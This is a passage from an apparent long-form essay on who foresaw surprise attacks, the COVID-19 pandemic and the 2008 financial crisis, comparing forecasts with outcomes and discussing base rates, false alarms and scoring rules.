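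The people who counted weapons in the 1930s had a mixed record, so Chamberlain's misjudgment doesn't clearly favour their method. In April 1938 the British chiefs of staff estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, and they had tended to assume that it would not risk war until it was ready. In November the British military attaché in Berlin used the same kind of evidence and correctly predicted war for the autumn of 1939, because he expected the German army to be at peak efficiency then. Robert Vansittart, a senior Foreign Office official who had long distrusted the Nazis, was right about their aims without relying mainly on weapons counts.

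Yarhi-Milo did not try to establish which group judged intentions correctly, and she studied long-term political aims, so her findings are little help in judging who would better forecast an attack next month. But they show that the two kinds of evidence are hard to keep apart. US intelligence used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate future Soviet forces, then used those estimates to infer Soviet intentions, which is another way of counting the same evidence twice.

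Her pattern doesn't hold in every crisis. American intelligence analysts in 1962 and Israeli analysts in 1973 had detailed information about weapons, but set it aside in favor of a theory about what the other side wanted.

### The crises that nobody investigates

The table sorts the cases by whether the forces could attack and whether they did. Cuba is missing because the Soviet Union deployed missiles there without attacking.

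| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability present** | Egypt and Syria, October 1973; the Taliban, 2021; Russia, February 2022; Hamas, 2023; Israel against Iran, 2025 | Egypt, May 1973; India and Pakistan, 2001–02; Russia, spring 2021; North Korea, 2024–25 |
| **Capability absent** | Almost none, though October 2023 looked like this to many Israeli officers | Most pairs of hostile countries, most of the time |

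A list of surprise attacks contains only cases from the top left of the table. Every attacker there had the capability to attack, so warnings based on capability would always have been right, and predictions that the attacker would not dare would always have been wrong. The reverse is true for the cases in the top right.

Suppose armies mass on a border in 100 crises and attack in ten. An analyst who always predicts war foresees all ten attacks but is wrong about the other 90 crises. One who always predicts peace is right 90 times but misses the ten attacks, which are the cases that later become famous. The first analyst looks brilliant if we count only the attacks, but neither has shown any ability to tell a real plan from a bluff.

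Kent, defending his profession, said that formal estimates had correctly predicted how foreign governments would behave in hundreds of cases. He was not a neutral judge, and he did not list the cases. But if he was even roughly right, reasoning about intent works better in ordinary times than Cuba suggests.

A fair comparison would choose military build-ups without regard to how they ended, then check what each group forecast for each build-up and why. Build-ups that didn't lead to war are the hardest to find because governments rarely investigate them. Israel held a national inquiry into the warnings of October 1973, but not into those of that spring, when military intelligence had looked at many of the same Egyptian units and correctly predicted that there would be no war.

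## Who recognised the COVID-19 pandemic early?

People who expected the COVID-19 outbreak to stay small reasoned mostly from earlier outbreaks. SARS, a disease caused by a related virus, emerged in southern China in late 2002. It infected more than 8,000 people and killed nearly 800, but health authorities stopped it by the summer of 2003, and many people trusted governments and doctors to do the same again.

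Detecting the outbreak was much easier than foreseeing the pandemic. Observers overseas noticed the first cases on the same day that health officials in Wuhan, China, wrote to hospitals about them. Two months later, many good forecasters still expected the virus to spread far less than it did.

### The first alerts

On 30 December 2019, Wuhan's health commission sent hospitals an urgent notice about pneumonia of unknown cause, and the notice soon leaked online. Li Wenliang, a Wuhan doctor, warned his former classmates in a chat group the same day, and the authorities summoned him for questioning within hours. In New York, the epidemiologist Marjorie Pollack received an email about the notice and began preparing an alert for ProMED, where she was deputy editor. ProMED's volunteers report disease outbreaks around the world.

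HealthMap, an automated system at Boston Children's Hospital that scans news and social media, narrowly beat her with an alert at 11:12 that night, according to AP's *Can AI flag disease outbreaks faster than humans*. But it rated the outbreak's seriousness at only 3 out of 5, and HealthMap's researchers took days to realise how important it was.

Pollack's team followed about half an hour later with ProMED's *Undiagnosed pneumonia* (2019), which had much more detail. It included translated Chinese news reports of 27 cases, seven of them critical. A ProMED moderator who had worked on SARS added that the online chatter was "very reminiscent" of the rumours in that outbreak, but did not predict an epidemic. The post was a request for information, and it praised the local government's openness.

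Helen Branswell, a reporter at the medical news site STAT who had covered SARS in Toronto, started following the story on New Year's Eve, according to The New York Times' *The Medical News Site That Saw the Coronavirus Coming Months Ago* (2020). The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* reprints her first article, from 4 January. Wuhan officials were saying that the disease did not spread between people. Ralph Baric, an American coronavirus expert, told her that nobody could know this before identifying the cause. But he also had a "gut feeling" that China's virologists would show how much they had improved since SARS.

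The Toronto company BlueDot used airline data to estimate where the disease might go next, in a study that Kraemer (2020) worked on and describes in *Air travel could spread Wuhan pneumonia to further international locations*. In the first three months of 2018, the most popular foreign destinations from Wuhan were Bangkok, with 38,457 passengers, followed by Hong Kong, Tokyo and Taipei. When he wrote on 20 January, Bangkok and Tokyo had confirmed cases. This was a good forecast of where the virus would go if the outbreak continued, but it included no estimate of how likely the outbreak was to continue.

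Flight data could also mislead. *Passengers' destinations from China*, a February 2020 paper, rated the risk of transmission into Africa and South America as low. The risk from travellers arriving directly from China may have been low, but Brazil's first case, confirmed later that month, was a man returning from Italy.

### Growth that the case counts hid

The most important evidence of what a virus can do is how fast infections multiply. Suppose 100 people have the virus and the total doubles every three days. The total is only 3,200 after 15 days, but reaches 102,400 (100 × 2¹⁰) after 30 days.

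Official counts lag far behind infections. Suppose an infected person takes nine days to fall ill, see a doctor and get a test result, and doctors find only one infection in ten. The table shows what the authorities would report, first with plenty of tests and then with laboratories able to confirm at most 20 cases a day.

| Day | Infections so far | Official count, enough tests | Official count, at most 20 a day |
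|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1,600 | 20 | 20 |
| 18 | 6,400 | 80 | 80 |
| 24 | 25,600 | 320 | 200 |
| 30 | 102,400 | 1,280 | 320 |

With enough tests, the official count is far too low but still doubles every three days, so a careful reader can see the danger. When tests are scarce, the count starts to rise by the same number each day, so the epidemic seems to be slowing even though infections quadruple between day 24 and day 30.

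Tests were scarce in Wuhan, so Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial College London estimated the size of the outbreak from cases found abroad. By 17 January, officials in Wuhan had confirmed 45 cases, and doctors in Thailand and Japan had found three more among travellers from the city. The group treated these travellers as a sample of Wuhan's population. About 3,300 people a day flew abroad from an airport serving 19 million, and the group assumed that a case would be detectable for ten days. An infected person therefore had about a 1 in 575 chance of being found abroad. Three such cases implied roughly 1,700 in Wuhan, almost 40 times the official number.

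According to *Estimating the Unreported Number of Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV) Cases in China*, the group soon raised its estimate to 4,000 cases by 18 January, with a 95% range of 1,000 to 9,700, and calculated that each infected person passed the virus to about 2.6 others. Even the low end of that range was more than 20 times the official count.

Genetic data showed how recently the virus had started to spread. Andrew Rambaut, a biologist at the University of Edinburgh, compared the first 14 published genomes and found hardly any differences. Viruses mutate at a fairly steady rate, so nearly identical ones must share a recent ancestor, which he dated to early December. If a single case in early December had become 4,000 by 18 January, the number had doubled about every four days. At the time, Rambaut found the recent date reassuring. He told STAT it suggested that China had a finely tuned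 surveillance system, because the virus had been detected so soon.

In the United States, too, a shortage of tests hid the spread. Many state laboratories could not get the test kits from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to work, although Tom Inglesby, who directed the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, said in February that the ability to test had been "distributed pretty widely". On 29 February the biologist Trevor Bedford compared virus genomes from two patients in Washington state and concluded that the virus had probably been spreading there unnoticed for weeks. Later research suggested that the two infections had separate origins, but he was right that the virus had been spreading unnoticed.

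Japan quarantined the Diamond Princess, a cruise ship, in early February. The authorities knew how many people were on board and tested most of them, which was not possible in a city. By 20 February they had found 634 infections among about 3,700 people, and roughly half of the infected had no symptoms when tested. A country that tested only people with symptoms would therefore miss a large share of its cases. *Novel coronavirus 2019-nCoV (COVID-19)*, an early modelling paper, cited the ship and clusters in Germany and France as signs that the virus was highly transmissible.

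### Why SARS was a poor guide

Health authorities stopped SARS by isolating the sick, which was enough because patients did not infect others before they had symptoms. The new virus could spread before symptoms appeared, and evidence of this accumulated during January and February 2020.

A team under Hiroshi Nishiura in Japan estimated that people fell ill, on average, only four days after the person who infected them did. Another study put the average time from infection to symptoms at 5.8 days. If patients had infected others only after falling ill, the first figure should have been at least as large as the second, so many of them must have passed the virus on while they still felt well.

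Spread before symptoms makes an epidemic much harder to contain. Imperial estimated that each case caused 2.6 new infections. If 40% of those happened before symptoms appeared, then even if doctors isolated every patient at the first symptom, each would already have infected 2.6 × 0.4 = 1.04 people, and the epidemic would keep growing.

Some of the clearest arguments based on SARS appeared in comments on an amateur's warning. *Concerning the recent Wuhan coronavirus outbreak* was posted in late January on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people interested in using evidence to do good. It gave a better than 2% chance that the outbreak would kill more than 50 million people within a year. One reader doubted the high estimates of how contagious the virus was, because SARS had done much more damage abroad by a similar stage. Another became more sceptical of a worldwide pandemic because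 Thailand had found 14 cases, none of them infected there.

The first of these readers later explained the mistake. With both viruses, a few patients infect many people while most infect hardly anyone, and this pattern was stronger for the new virus. Most imported cases would therefore cause little further spread until one started a large outbreak, so a few weeks without a large outbreak abroad were weak evidence of safety.

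People who doubted that governments could control the virus also made mistakes. When China closed off Wuhan in late January, many public health experts said the quarantine would have little effect on the epidemic. By 21 February, new cases in China were levelling off. Gerardo Chowell, whose team at Georgia State University had correctly forecast the slowdown in the rest of China, told STAT, "I think that we'll control this." He was right about most of China that spring, but the virus was already spreading in other countries.

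### Who expected a pandemic

Several epidemiologists warned on 26 January that containment might fail. Allison McGeer, a Canadian specialist who had caught SARS in 2003, thought failure was becoming more likely as scientists learned more. Ferguson said governments should plan for it. Bedford told Branswell, "If it's not contained shortly, I think we are looking at a pandemic." Inglesby also wanted countries to start planning, but added that he was "not making a prediction".

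These warnings were early, public and based on the right evidence, but they are hard to score because they were all conditional. Bedford came closest to a forecast, but he didn't say how likely containment was.

Health agencies were slower to speak plainly. US officials said on 21 January that the risk to the American public was low for now. Advisers to the World Health Organization (WHO) were divided that week over whether to declare an international emergency, and the WHO declared one on 30 January. Nancy Messonnier of the CDC had already told Branswell that everything her agency did "might not be enough". On 25 February she told reporters that the virus would spread in the United States and only the timing was uncertain. The WHO called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March.

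Journalists' records varied widely. In Slate Star Codex's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020), Scott Alexander recalls a tweet in which the news site Vox asked whether this would be a deadly pandemic and answered "No." On 6 February, Vox's Kelsey Piper wrote that the virus "likely won't be a nightmare pandemic" but that nobody could yet rule one out, and she soon urged readers to stock up on essentials. Alexander points out that her forecast was, strictly speaking, wrong but her advice was right.

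He thinks the same was true of the technically minded amateurs who raised the alarm, such as the investor Balaji Srinivasan and the economist Robin Hanson. In his view they may not have thought a pandemic likelier than the experts did, but saw that even a 10% chance justified preparing for one. Grabo made the same point about Pearl Harbor. Alexander's explanation is plausible but hard to test, since most of these people never published a probability. (How much luck was involved is a separate problem, and one that needs their later forecasts.)

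The forum post put the chance of a disaster with 50 million deaths at 2%. COVID-19 killed about 1.8 million people in 2020 by official counts, so that disaster did not happen, but this does not make the forecast wrong. The author also wrote in January that a vaccine would take about a year, which was more accurate than the official estimates.

### The forecast of 3%

Superforecasters did badly on a question about the virus's spread. On 20 February they gave a 3% chance that the WHO would report more than 200,000 cases by 20 March, according to Slate Star Codex and the Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication's *New blog*. The WHO's count passed 200,000 on 19 March.

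The public version, Good Judgment Open's *How many total cases of Wuhan coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will have been reported* (2020), confirms the wording. It opened on 28 January and offered five ranges for the total number of cases the WHO would have reported as of 20 March, the highest being "More than 200,000". The 3% comes from the two later accounts, but it fits the figures that the consultancy Eurasia Group published at the time. In its *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020), the probability of between 100,000 and 200,000 cases peaked at 96% in early March, which left at most 4% for all the other ranges.

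The forecast was more reasonable in February than it looks now. The WHO had counted about 76,000 cases by then, nearly all in China, where the epidemic was slowing. Other countries had reported only 1,073. For the world to reach 200,000 cases within 29 days, the count outside China had to rise to roughly 120,000, doubling about every four days. The virus had spread that fast in Wuhan in January, so the superforecasters were in effect almost certain that other countries would slow it down or fail to test enough people.

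The Winton Centre reports that the forecasters stayed at 3% for two more weeks, which is harder to defend. By 5 March, countries outside China had reported nearly 15,000 cases, so their count had been doubling slightly faster than every four days. Even if it slowed to one doubling every five days, it could still reach 120,000 in time.

By 13 March the superforecasters had raised the probability to just 13%. The WHO had then counted 125,288 cases, about 7,000 more than the day before. Eurasia Group extended the recent daily increases and projected about 190,000 cases by 20 March, though it warned that growth could speed up. But its projection combined about 81,000 cases in China, where growth had almost stopped, with about 44,000 elsewhere, which were growing by nearly a fifth every day. Even if growth outside China had slowed to 15% a day, the world total would have been about 216,000 by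 20 March.

The 3% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.94 and the 13% forecast 0.76 (lower is better). Both scores come from a single question, so they are weak evidence of how good superforecasters are in general. Philip Tetlock, who helped found Good Judgment, argued a few months later that superforecasters had often forecast the pandemic better than scientists had. Penn Today's *Superforecasters are making eerily accurate predictions about COVID-19* reports that he told Time experts had been "really good at warning us about the fundamental danger" but were perhaps less nimble afterwards. Tetlock was not a neutral judge, and the superforecasters were not nimble on this question either.

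The people who wrote the questions underestimated the virus too. On 21 February, Good Judgment Open asked about deaths by 1 June in *How many fatalities caused by the Wuhan coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020), and the highest answer range was "More than 5,500". The WHO had counted more than 5,500 deaths by 15 March.

### How Metaculus did

Metaculus' *How many human infections of the 2019 novel coronavirus (2019-nCoV)* (2020) opened on 19 January and had a range that ended at 100,000 infections for the whole year. When it closed on 10 February, members gave a 79% chance that the true figure would be higher. That was a good forecast, though it left a 21% chance of fewer than 100,000 infections when the WHO had already confirmed about 40,000 cases.

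A replacement question, Metaculus' *How many infections of COVID-19 will be estimated to have occurred* (2020), allowed answers up to a billion. In late January members thought there was about a 7% chance of exceeding that. When the question closed in late March, their median forecast was 331 million and the chance of more than a billion had risen to 29%. The answer turned out to be more than a billion. Members were less worried about deaths, and in early February their median forecast for the year was slightly over 10,000, up from about 3,500.

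Even a short-term forecast could be too low. Metaculus' *How many total confirmed cases of coronavirus outside of China* (2020) closed on 1 March with a median forecast of 7,850 for the next day. The confirmed total was 9,170. Some of the gap may come from members who had not updated their forecasts.

### What the surveys of experts measured

Thomas McAndrew and Nicholas Reich asked American infectious-disease modellers for numerical predictions every week from 18 February to 11 May (*An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, 2022). Forty-one experts took part, about 19 in a typical week. The researchers turned each expert's answers into a probability distribution and averaged the distributions with equal weights.

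In every survey, the experts forecast the total number of confirmed US cases by the end of that week. In the first four surveys, the median of the pooled forecast was 51% too low on average. Over the next nine, the average error was only 2.5%, although overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out in that figure. The 90% range contained the true number in all 13 surveys. Well-calibrated ranges would contain it in about 12, so the experts as a group judged their uncertainty well.

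They also saw how deadly the pandemic might become. On 16 March, when about 100 Americans had died, the pooled forecast gave a 45% chance of more than 250,000 US deaths by the end of the year. The reported total was 336,802. The 90% range in that survey started at 6,000, so it was too wide to be much use for planning, but the warning that deaths could pass a quarter of a million was clear. The modellers understood how large the epidemic could become better than how fast it was growing that week.

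The weekly forecasts were harder because reported cases depend on testing as well as on the virus. Metaculus members also badly underestimated the number of reported American cases in late March, largely because New York expanded testing faster than they expected.

In April 2020, a British survey reported in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) asked 140 experts and 2,086 laypeople the same four questions. It asked each person for a best guess and for a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer.

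| Question | Experts' median | Public's median | Outcome | Experts whose range held it | Public whose range held it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths in 2020 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections in 2020 | 4 million | 250,000 | 6.4 million | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, world | 10 | 50 | 4.6 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 40 | 11.8 | 57% | 20% |

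If people had judged their uncertainty well, about 75% of their ranges would have contained the correct answer. Recchia and colleagues found that the experts fell well short of that and that the public did far worse, even the quarter who scored best on a numeracy test. The public thought the disease was much rarer and much deadlier than it was. These errors partly cancelled out, so their estimate of total deaths was not much further off than the experts'.

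The survey is weaker evidence about epidemiologists in particular, because the researchers recruited the experts on social media and only 19 of the 140 were epidemiologists, while 65 were statisticians. It also took place in April, too late to test who recognised the pandemic early. *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, which surveyed people in the UK in March, found the same ordering, with health workers forecasting better than others, but both groups underestimated the pandemic's scale and length.

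The British experts may look more overconfident than the American modellers only because the two studies scored forecasts differently. Recchia and colleagues scored each person separately. McAndrew and Reich scored a pooled forecast, and averaging the views of people who disagree produces wide ranges.

Later studies compared human forecasters with mathematical models on the same targets. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* reviews three of them, one on influenza and two on COVID-19. Humans tended to forecast cases better than the models. In the two COVID-19 studies, however, the combined models forecast deaths better. Deaths follow cases after a delay, so forecasts of them depend more on numbers already known.

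### Outbreaks that stayed smaller

Most disease alerts do not lead to epidemics. The ProMED post of 30 December linked to four alerts about plague in China from the previous month, none of which led to an epidemic. In November 2023 ProMED reported "undiagnosed pneumonia" in Chinese children (Greek City Times, 2023), in almost the same words as in 2019. The cause was a wave of familiar infections.

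Experts have also predicted disasters that never came. Some thought H5N1 bird flu could kill up to 200 million people, but it has killed only several hundred since 2003. During the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci quoted a CDC projection of a million cases within months, but there were about 30,000 in the end. She also warned that institutions were failing and that people did not understand exponential growth, and she said much the same about COVID-19 in February 2020.

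The CDC's projection assumed that nobody would take further steps to control Ebola. Such steps were taken, so the projection was too high, whereas many people underestimated COVID-19. In 2014, forecasters were right to trust institutions to act rather than extend the growth curve. Recchia and colleagues cite research which found that only 37% of published forecasts of that epidemic came within half of the actual death toll. Four of seven "best case" forecasts were still too high.

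A forecaster therefore has to measure growth and also judge whether the response can bring the number of new infections per case below one. The response could do this for Ebola because patients are most infectious when they are visibly ill. Isolating the sick was not enough on its own for COVID-19, and the evidence for this was public by late February.

### Countries that looked prepared

Measures of countries' preparedness for an outbreak were a poor guide to what happened. In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, working with the Economist Intelligence Unit, published the Global Health Security Index. It scored 195 countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first with 83.5 out of 100 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. New Zealand was 35th and Vietnam 50th.

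By the end of 2020 the United States had reported more than 330,000 COVID-19 deaths and the United Kingdom more than 75,000. New Zealand had reported 25 and Vietnam 35. Both countries had closed their borders early and traced contacts aggressively.

The index mostly scored resources and plans, much as *The Military Balance* lists tanks, and could not show whether a government would use them in time. But raw death counts aren't an entirely fair test of the index, because countries with high scores tend to have older populations and record deaths more completely. When researchers later adjusted for both, countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates, though the United States remained an exception.

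### Outbreak forecasts since 2025

Metaculus members came close in a more recent forecast, though their question was far easier than predicting a pandemic from the first few cases. The Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an Ebola outbreak in September 2025. In October, the members' median forecast was about 50 deaths before 2026, with the middle half of the forecast between 42 and 65. The outbreak ended in December with 45 deaths, most of which had already happened by October.

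Members also forecast when the current strain of H5N1 would have infected more than 500,000 people. Their median forecast was June 2032, so their accuracy may not be known for years.

Researchers in Boston have built BEACON, an alert service that combines HealthMap's data with a language model and human experts. One of its founders told Boston University that it would report outbreaks very quickly and accurately. In December 2019, HealthMap's alert went out on the same day as Wuhan's notice, so a faster report would have made little difference. The alert was rated 3 out of 5, and a higher rating might have helped more.

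## Who foresaw financial crashes?

The 2008 financial crisis started with American mortgages. Banks had bundled them into securities and sold these to investors around the world. US house prices began to fall in 2006, more and more borrowers stopped paying, and lenders cut off banks they suspected of holding the losses. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. Nearly 50 countries were in recession in 2009, according to Ahir and Loungani's *There Will Be Growth in the Spring*.

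Most official forecasters and bankers did not see the crisis coming, but some economists warned that falling house prices would cause a recession, usually because they were watching how fast debts were growing. Later research on 42 countries supports them. When debts and asset prices have both grown fast, a crisis is several times as likely as usual, but more often than not none arrives within three years.

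### What officials, bankers and reporters said

*No One Saw This Coming* (Bezemer, 2009) collects forecasts from before the crisis. In February 2005 Alan Greenspan, chair of the US Federal Reserve, told a congressional committee that he did not expect a housing bubble to collapse. He also thought new financial products had spread risk more widely and made the financial system more resilient. In 2006 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) saw little evidence that the likely falls in house prices would lead to a systemic crisis.

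Bankers did no better. Josef Ackermann, the head of Deutsche Bank, later recalled a lunch in July 2007 where leading bankers and Federal Reserve officials discussed dangers to the financial system, and the trouble in risky mortgages was not high on the agenda. Two months later, the US forecasting firm Macroeconomic Advisers put the chance of a recession below 50%. A recession began that December, though that alone doesn't make it a bad forecast.

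Some journalists passed on what economists told them. In December 2006 USA Today reported that optimists far outnumbered pessimists among economists, and that only a handful expected a recession led by housing. The economist Paul Krugman had given New York Times readers a better warning in a column of August 2005, when he diagnosed a housing bubble about a year before prices turned. *Pop! Goes the Bubble* (Krugman 2026) links to that column.

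### Twelve people who warned

Bezemer looked for people whose warnings met four conditions:

- They explained how they had reached their conclusion.
- They predicted a recession as well as a fall in house prices, and explained the connection.
- They made the prediction themselves, in public.
- They gave some indication of when it would happen.

Twelve people met all the conditions. Two well-known economists failed the last one because they didn't say when trouble might come. Raghuram Rajan argued in 2005 that bankers' incentives endangered the economy, and Claudio Borio of the Bank for International Settlements wrote in 2004 that markets for tradable securities might make some crises more likely.

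The twelve forecasts varied a lot in precision and accuracy, as these six show.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Kurt Richebächer, newsletter writer | September 2001: the US housing bubble will burst "in the foreseeable future" and cause a deep recession | House prices fell from 2006, and the recession began in December 2007 |
| Fred Harrison, British commentator | 2005: UK property will turn in late 2007 or early 2008 | UK house prices began to collapse in November 2007 |
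| Nouriel Roubini, New York University | Summer 2005: US house prices will probably fall by at least 30% after inflation within three years | Prices in 20 large urban areas eventually fell by more than 30% |
| Dean Baker, Washington think tank | November 2006: the US economy will shrink by 0.7% in 2007 | It grew by 2%, and the recession began at the end of the year |
| Wynne Godley and colleagues, Levy Economics Institute | April 2007: US growth will slow almost to zero by 2008, then recover towards 3% in 2009–10 | The economy shrank by about 3% in 2009 |
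| Steve Keen, University of Western Sydney | December 2006: Australia will have a recession and may already be in one | Australia's annual output kept growing through the crisis |

Keen seemed to be right when Bezemer was writing in June 2009, because Australia's central bank then expected output to fall by 1% that year.

Most of the twelve distrusted growth that depended on rising debt. Godley built this concern into what Bezemer calls an accounting model, which tracks payments between households, firms, banks and the government. One sector's spending is another's income, and one sector's debt is another's asset, so the accounts must balance. If households spend more than they earn, the model must include whoever lends them the difference and the resulting debt.

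Godley argued in 2006 that a small slowdown in household borrowing would be enough to push the US economy into a long slump. An invented example shows how slower borrowing can cause a recession. Households earn 100, borrow 8 and spend 108. The next year they earn the same but borrow only 4, so they spend 104. Their debts are still rising, but shop sales have fallen by nearly 4%.

The model used by Macroeconomic Advisers had about 600 variables, but none for debt or the flow of credit, so someone who relied on it alone could not have foreseen a debt crisis. The Levy Economics Institute's *Why some economists could see the crisis coming* recounts that policymakers had resisted adding such variables because they thought nobody could easily identify a bubble or predict its effects.

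The twelve were united more by a worry about debt than by a common model. Bezemer names only Godley, Keen and the American economist Michael Hudson as having explicit accounting models. Harrison relied on an 18-year cycle in property prices. Richebächer and the stockbroker Peter Schiff followed the Austrian School, whose economists see saving and production as the basis of lasting growth.

### The warnings that Bezemer did not count

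Bezemer argues that lucky guessers would have had many different reasons, whereas his twelve forecasters had similar ones. This is some evidence against luck, but it doesn't rule out shared pessimism. Suppose that every year from 1997, 40 economists who worry about debt predict a crash within two years. If the crash comes in 2008, the forecasts they made in 2006 and 2007 are right, and for the same reason, but their previous nine were wrong.

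Some of the real twelve were very early. Richebächer's warning came six years before the recession. The Danish-based economist Jakob Brøchner Madsen said in 2003 that the world was heading for its worst recession since the Second World War. Bezemer also applied his timing rule unevenly, because he accepted "the foreseeable future", which is hardly more specific than the timing Rajan gave.

Other economists worried about the wrong crisis. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Macroeconomics Predicted the Wrong Crisis* describes how analysts before 2008 focused on the "China problem", the lopsided trade and lending between China and the United States.

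Bezemer's list refutes the claim that nobody saw the crisis coming. But without a count of false alarms, it can't tell us how often economists who think this way are right. (Whether people who called one shock go on to forecast others well is a separate question.)

### What mortgage managers did with their own homes

People who traded mortgage securities had better information about the housing market than almost anyone. After the crisis, many Americans suspected that these traders had known a crash was coming and kept selling the securities for their bonuses. Cheng, Raina and Xiong tested this in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014) by checking what such people did with their own homes. Someone who expects house prices to crash has a strong reason to sell, or at least not to buy a second house, whatever incentives their employer gives them.

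The researchers took names from the attendance list of the industry's largest conference in 2006. They chose mid-level managers, such as vice presidents and managing directors, and traced their home purchases and sales in public records. They compared these managers with two groups who had no special knowledge of housing. The first group was stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders, but who worked for similar firms and probably also received large bonuses in the boom. The second was lawyers who did not specialise in property, who stood in for wealthy people in general.

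The mortgage managers increased their exposure to housing between 2004 and 2006, mainly by buying second homes and moving to more expensive houses, and they did not sell before the crash. The increase was larger in Southern California, where the bubble was bigger, than around New York. Their homes performed significantly worse as investments than those of the other two groups. Managers at firms whose shares later did badly had especially poor results.

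Cheng and colleagues could not see the managers' other investments, so some managers may have protected themselves by betting against housing companies. The managers also lived in different neighbourhoods from the borrowers whose loans failed first, and might have expected trouble only in those borrowers' neighbourhoods. Still, it is hard to believe that most of them foresaw a national crash while buying second homes. In a 2012 draft, Cheng and colleagues reported that property lawyers had done better than the mortgage managers with their own homes.

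Access to data was therefore not enough to foresee the crash. The managers priced mortgage securities every day, but many seem to have shared the general belief that house prices would hold up.

### How often forecasters predict recessions

Professional forecasters rarely predict a recession before the year in which it happens. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compares private economists' average growth forecasts with outcomes in 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. It defines a recession as a year in which output fell, which happened in 153 of 1,306 cases.

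| Date of forecast | Recessions forecast, out of 153 | False alarms, out of 1,153 other years |
|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 |

Even in October of the recession year, the consensus forecast was still for growth in 35 of the 153 recessions. The IMF's forecasts were almost identical. In January 2008, private economists expected the US economy to grow by about 3% in 2009. Over the next two years, they gradually lowered that forecast to the actual result, a fall of about 3%.

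BNN Bloomberg (2019) reported an even worse record for the IMF since 1988. By the spring of the year in which each downturn occurred, the IMF had forecast 111 of them, fewer than a quarter.

Forecasters lowered their forecasts between April and October of the year before in 134 of the 153 recessions, but not by nearly enough. An and colleagues found that forecasters also missed strong booms, which suggests that they had trouble predicting any large departure from normal. The researchers also mention that wrongly predicting a recession may hurt a forecaster's reputation more than correctly predicting one helps it.

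These counts make the forecasters look a little worse than they were. A single growth forecast can hide a serious risk. Suppose an economist sees a 30% chance that output will fall by 2% and a 70% chance that it will grow by 3%. Her average forecast is 1.5% growth (0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 2), so the study would count her as having missed any recession that followed. Many of the recessions happened together in 2009, so the 153 cases are not independent. But forecasters did no better before 2009. Of the 70 earlier recessions, the consensus had predicted none by April of the preceding year and one by October.

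### Measuring the build-up of debt

In finance, a measurable build-up of vulnerability plays the same role as evidence of capability in war. Large debts mean that a fall in prices could ruin both borrowers and their banks, just as troops at a border mean that an army could attack. If a house worth 100 loses 20% of its value, the bank can sell it and recover a mortgage of 50 in full, but not one of 95. Nobody plans a crash, so intent matters mainly in guessing whether governments will rescue banks.

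In *Predictable Financial Crises*, Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022) measured how much such a build-up raises the risk, using data from 42 countries between 1950 and 2016. They counted a crisis when bank shares fell by more than 30% and many banks failed, or when creditors panicked and withdrew short-term funding from banks. By this definition, a crisis began in about 4% of country-years (one country in one year).

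Their warning sign, the "red zone", requires fast growth in both debt and prices over the previous three years. It has two versions:

- **Business:** firms' debts rise by more than about 9 percentage points of annual output, and share prices rise by more than about 30% after inflation.
- **Household:** household debts rise by more than about 7.6 percentage points of annual output, and house prices rise by more than about 14% after inflation.

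These thresholds pick out the top fifth of the sample for debt growth and the top third for price growth. A crisis began within three years in 45% of business cases and 37% of household cases. When neither debt nor prices had grown fast, a crisis followed in about 7% of cases.

The combination matters, because when firms' debts had grown fast but share prices were in the bottom third, a crisis followed within three years only 19% of the time.

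### Hits and false alarms

Each country-year in the red zone counts as one alarm in the table, so a three-year boom produces three alarms. This is why 34 correct business alarms preceded only 20 crises.

| Rule | Alarms | Followed by a crisis within three years | False alarms | Crises with an alarm in the previous three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 75 | 34 (45%) | 41 | 20 of 50 |
| Household | 114 | 42 (37%) | 72 | 21 of 44 |
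| Either | 170 | 61 (36%) | 109 | 32 of 50 |
| Both at once | 19 | 15 (79%) | 4 | 7 of 44 |
| Either, with lower thresholds | 515 | 103 (20%) | 412 | 41 of 50 |

A central bank that wants few false alarms can wait until both versions apply, but it would miss most crises. The lower thresholds would have given it a warning before 41 of the 50 crises, but four out of five alarms would have been false.

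An average country would have about two crises in 50 years. The "either" rule would raise an alarm in six or seven of those years. A crisis would follow within three years of two or three of the alarms, and the other four would be false. The rule would give warning of roughly two-thirds of crises.

The business rule would slightly improve a forecaster's Brier score (lower is better). About 12% of country-years came within three years before a crisis, so a forecaster who always gave a 12% chance would score 0.106. Giving 45% in the red zone and 10% otherwise would lower the score to 0.099. The gain is small because red zones are rare and many crises happen without one.

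Greenwood and colleagues set their thresholds using data from the whole period, which a forecaster at the time would not have had, so they repeated the test with thresholds based only on earlier years. The added risk fell from 38 to 34 percentage points in the business version and from 30 to 24 in the household version. The pattern was also visible in data that ended in 2000, so an economist could have found it before the crisis. However, many of the alarms and crises clustered in the 2000s, which makes the evidence weaker than the counts suggest.

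The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006. When the model also includes conditions abroad, the estimated US risk of a crisis within three years is 31% in 2002 and 51% in 2006. Germany had no credit boom of its own, but its estimated risk in 2007 is 37%, and it had a crisis in 2008.

The researchers conclude that governments should usually act on such alarms, for example by making banks hold more capital. They point out that economies grew at a normal rate after false alarms. But we can't tell from this what it would have cost to restrain lending when there was no need.

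### Why nobody can name the date

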